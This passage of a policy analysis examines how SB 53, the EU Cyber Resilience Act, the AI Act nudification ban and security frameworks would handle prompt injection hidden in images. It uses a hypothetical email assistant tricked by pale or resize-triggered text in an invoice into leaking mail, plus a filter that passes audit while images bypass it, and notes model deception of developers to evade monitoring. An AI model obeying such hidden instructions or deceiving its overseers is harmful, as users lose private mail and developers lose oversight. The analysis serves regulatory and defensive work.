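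SB 53 also has a much higher threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A thousand attacks that each used an invoice to steal one person's mail would fall far below that. Basing the rule on harm avoids disputes about labels, but authorities may not hear about a common weakness until it causes a disaster.

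Under SB 53, one kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report this even if no one has been hurt. Deciding whether a model was deceptive or had followed an instruction hidden in a picture would require the kind of classification that a rule triggered by harm usually avoids.

### An invoice under the Cyber Resilience Act

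Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the duty to report depends on whether a product has an actively exploited vulnerability, not on how much harm results. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

Suppose a criminal sends the invoice with pale hidden text to one of the email assistant maker's customers. If the assistant is sold as an app, it is a product under the Act, along with the online processing it needs to work, but the Act may not cover an assistant that exists only as a website.

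The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" describes prompt injection well. The manufacturer can't easily argue that the problem lies in all language models rather than in its product, because it also chose to let the assistant send mail without the user's approval.

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The criminal's theft would meet this condition, unlike a security researcher's demonstration in a test account. The definition doesn't depend on whether the instruction arrived as text or in an image.

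The evidence is difficult to get. The assistant gave the customer the right amount, so nobody may notice the theft for weeks. If the criminal used an optimised perturbation, the manufacturer might know that mail had leaked without being able to show how. The manufacturer could still have to report under a separate duty for severe incidents, which covers events that affect a product's ability to protect sensitive data.

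The category could also affect how many reports the authorities receive. The manufacturer might report the pale text and start extracting and filtering words from every uploaded file. A month later, another criminal might succeed with a picture whose instruction appears only after resizing. If the manufacturer regards "prompt injection" as one vulnerability that it has already reported, it may see no need for a second report. These are better treated as two vulnerabilities, because the fix for the first left the second open. A record of when each instruction became readable would make this clear.

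### A ban defined by the output

On 2 December 2026, the EU began to prohibit certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban came in the same year as what iKNOW Politics called the "Grok scandal". *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

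The ban concerns images, video, audio and similar material. Material depicting adults counts only if it realistically shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies to a provider only if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or is a foreseeable and reproducible result that the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent.

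This reverses an odd feature of NIST's misuse category, which applies only if a user gets round a restriction. Here, a company that never built a safeguard is in more trouble than one whose safeguard occasionally fails:

| Case | NIST's goal category | Provider's position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no safeguard | None | Prohibited if the result was foreseeable and reproducible |
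| User defeats a weak safeguard with a simple trick | Misuse enablement | Prohibited if the safeguards were inadequate against foreseeable misuse |
| User makes significant technical changes to a well-protected system | Misuse enablement | Probably allowed |
| User gets a picture of a real person in a bikini | Depends on whether there was a restriction | Outside the ban if no intimate parts are visible |

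Many of the Grok images would fall outside the ban because it excludes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear that don't reveal intimate parts. Consent was unknown for many of the adults pictured. The separate rule on child sexual abuse material doesn't depend on consent.

The ban also gives providers a reason to check more than text. The Omnibus lists possible safeguards, including guardrails on prompts, refusal training and filters on output. Suppose an app blocks typed requests to undress someone but obeys the same request written on the uploaded photograph. That trick should be reasonably foreseeable by now, and if it is, a text filter alone is unlikely to be adequate. A classifier that examines the finished picture would work however the request arrived.

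A rule about outputs removes the need to classify the attack, but people still have to judge whether the safeguard is adequate, and that standard remains somewhat uncertain. The Omnibus refers to measures that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, but it gives no permitted failure rate. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

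### From a category to a control

Compliance teams often use tables that map each threat to controls (measures an organisation should have in place). A team that finds "prompt injection" there can look up which controls to document. If the table has no row for images, the team may never consider them.

Three widely used frameworks deal with the problem at different levels of detail:

| Framework | What it contains | Where an injection in an image fits |
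|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI within an organisation, with 38 reference controls | In the organisation's own risk assessment, if someone thinks of it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security requirements in 13 principles, from design to end of life | Indirect prompt injection |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | 243 control objectives in 18 domains, in its first version | "Model manipulation", a broad heading that includes direct and indirect prompt injection |

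ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment but, as Huwyler notes, leaves the method to the organisation. A certificate shows that the organisation has a process for finding and treating risks, not that anyone tested a particular product with a doctored invoice.

ETSI's standard includes a useful provision that developers should manage the risks of functions they don't need. Its example is a multimodal model in a system that uses only one modality. A company whose chatbot handles only typed questions could follow this advice by turning off image input, but that wouldn't work for an assistant that has to read scanned invoices.

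Mapping tables can also be wrong or incomplete. Huwyler offers his taxonomy as an "Audit Checklist" and links its domains to several frameworks. He matches Misuse, which includes prompt injection, to two items in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, one on reviewing the risk management process and one on responding to previously unknown risks. He places MEASURE 2.7, the item on evaluating a system's security and resilience, beside Privacy instead.

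His links to ISO/IEC 42001 are harder to use because he matches poisoning to control 6.3.1 and drift to 6.4.1, and neither number is in the standard's list of controls. For the AI Act, he cites Articles 9 (risk management), 10 (data) and 72 (monitoring) but leaves out Article 15 (cybersecurity).

The mappings in Huwyler's paper also leave out the Adversarial domain, where he puts altered images. A team that relied on the paper alone would find something to document for the invoice with pale text but nothing for the optimised version, so its audit trail would omit an important attack. Huwyler keeps fuller mapping files in a public repository, which may fill this gap.

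### A filter that passes the audit

Suppose the company behind the email assistant adopts this control: "Detect and block prompt injection before it reaches the model." It buys a filter for typed text and tests it with 500 malicious messages. The filter blocks 490 of them. The company files the test report and marks the control complete.

But the assistant sends scanned invoices straight to its vision encoder, so the filter never sees them. Let $s$ be the share of attacks that arrive as images, and let $d_{\text{text}}$ and $d_{\text{image}}$ be the shares that the company blocks in each medium. The overall share it blocks is:

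$$D = (1-s)\,d_{\text{text}} + s\,d_{\text{image}}$$

Here $d_{\text{text}}$ is 0.98 and $d_{\text{image}}$ is 0. If half the attacks arrive as images, the company blocks 49% of them. But attackers choose $s$. Once they learn that images pass unchecked, they can send only images, and the filter's blocking rate falls to zero.

Nobody has lied in this example. The filter does block prompt injections and the 98% is accurate for typed messages. The problem is that the control covers every medium and the evidence covers only one. An auditor's choice of questions determines whether anyone notices:

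| Auditor's question | Company's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have a filter for prompt injection? | Yes | Pass |
| Have you tested it? | Yes, with 500 attacks | Pass |
| Which inputs reach the model without going through it? | Scanned invoices | Fail |
| Did you test the whole assistant with malicious images? | No | Fail |

The gap in this example is invented, but Chen, Tsai and colleagues found a similar one in an OpenClaw agent. The agent resisted typed messages alone but not typed messages combined with text in an image.

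Filtering words extracted from the invoices would only partly fix the problem. An auditor might learn more about the company's exposure by checking whether the assistant can send mail without the user's approval, and whether injected text can disable the approval requirement.

### Can auditors look past the label?

A good auditor would check more than the label, for example by asking for a diagram of every input, or by uploading a malicious invoice and watching what the assistant does. If auditors do this, it hardly matters that the control mentions only "prompt injection", and adding a row for every medium would mostly produce more paperwork.

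The EU has given officials some of the powers they need for this. The AI Office can order companies whose AI systems it supervises to provide access and explanations and to keep data and documents. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs an outside assessment before sale, the AI Office is also responsible for testing whether it complies.

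Most systems won't get such an assessment automatically. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside body to check them before sale. The provider of a CV tool will assess its own compliance, so whoever decides whether to test a scanned CV may work for the company that wants to sell the tool. An authority can investigate later, but it needs a reason to choose that tool.

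Even where an outside body is involved, its designation may not show that it knows how to test images. The Omnibus introduced codes for the kinds of AI each body is competent to assess. Conventional machine learning has separate codes for structured data, signals and audio, text, and images and video, but generative AI has a single code, AIH 0301, for all types of data. A body that has only ever tested text chatbots could hold the same code as one that specialises in testing whether voice assistants can be hijacked.

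Checklists may also encourage a narrow approach. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* turns the legal requirements into yes-or-no items, one of which is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. The answer can be "yes" even if every test used only text, though the question is sensible and an expert would go on to read the reports.

There is little direct evidence of what auditors will do under Article 15, because the duty hasn't started. Researchers could gather some by giving several audit teams the same assistant, which accepts images but filters only text. Half the teams would be told to check for "prompt injection" and the other half to check for "prompt injection through every accepted input". If both groups found the unfiltered images equally often, the label would matter little.

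Without waiting for a new taxonomy, an organisation can amend its existing control to require test evidence for every type of input the system accepts, including files as the model receives them after processing. This also gives an inexperienced auditor something specific to ask for. It wouldn't catch every failure caused by combined inputs, so the tests should include some pictures and questions that look harmless separately but are dangerous together.
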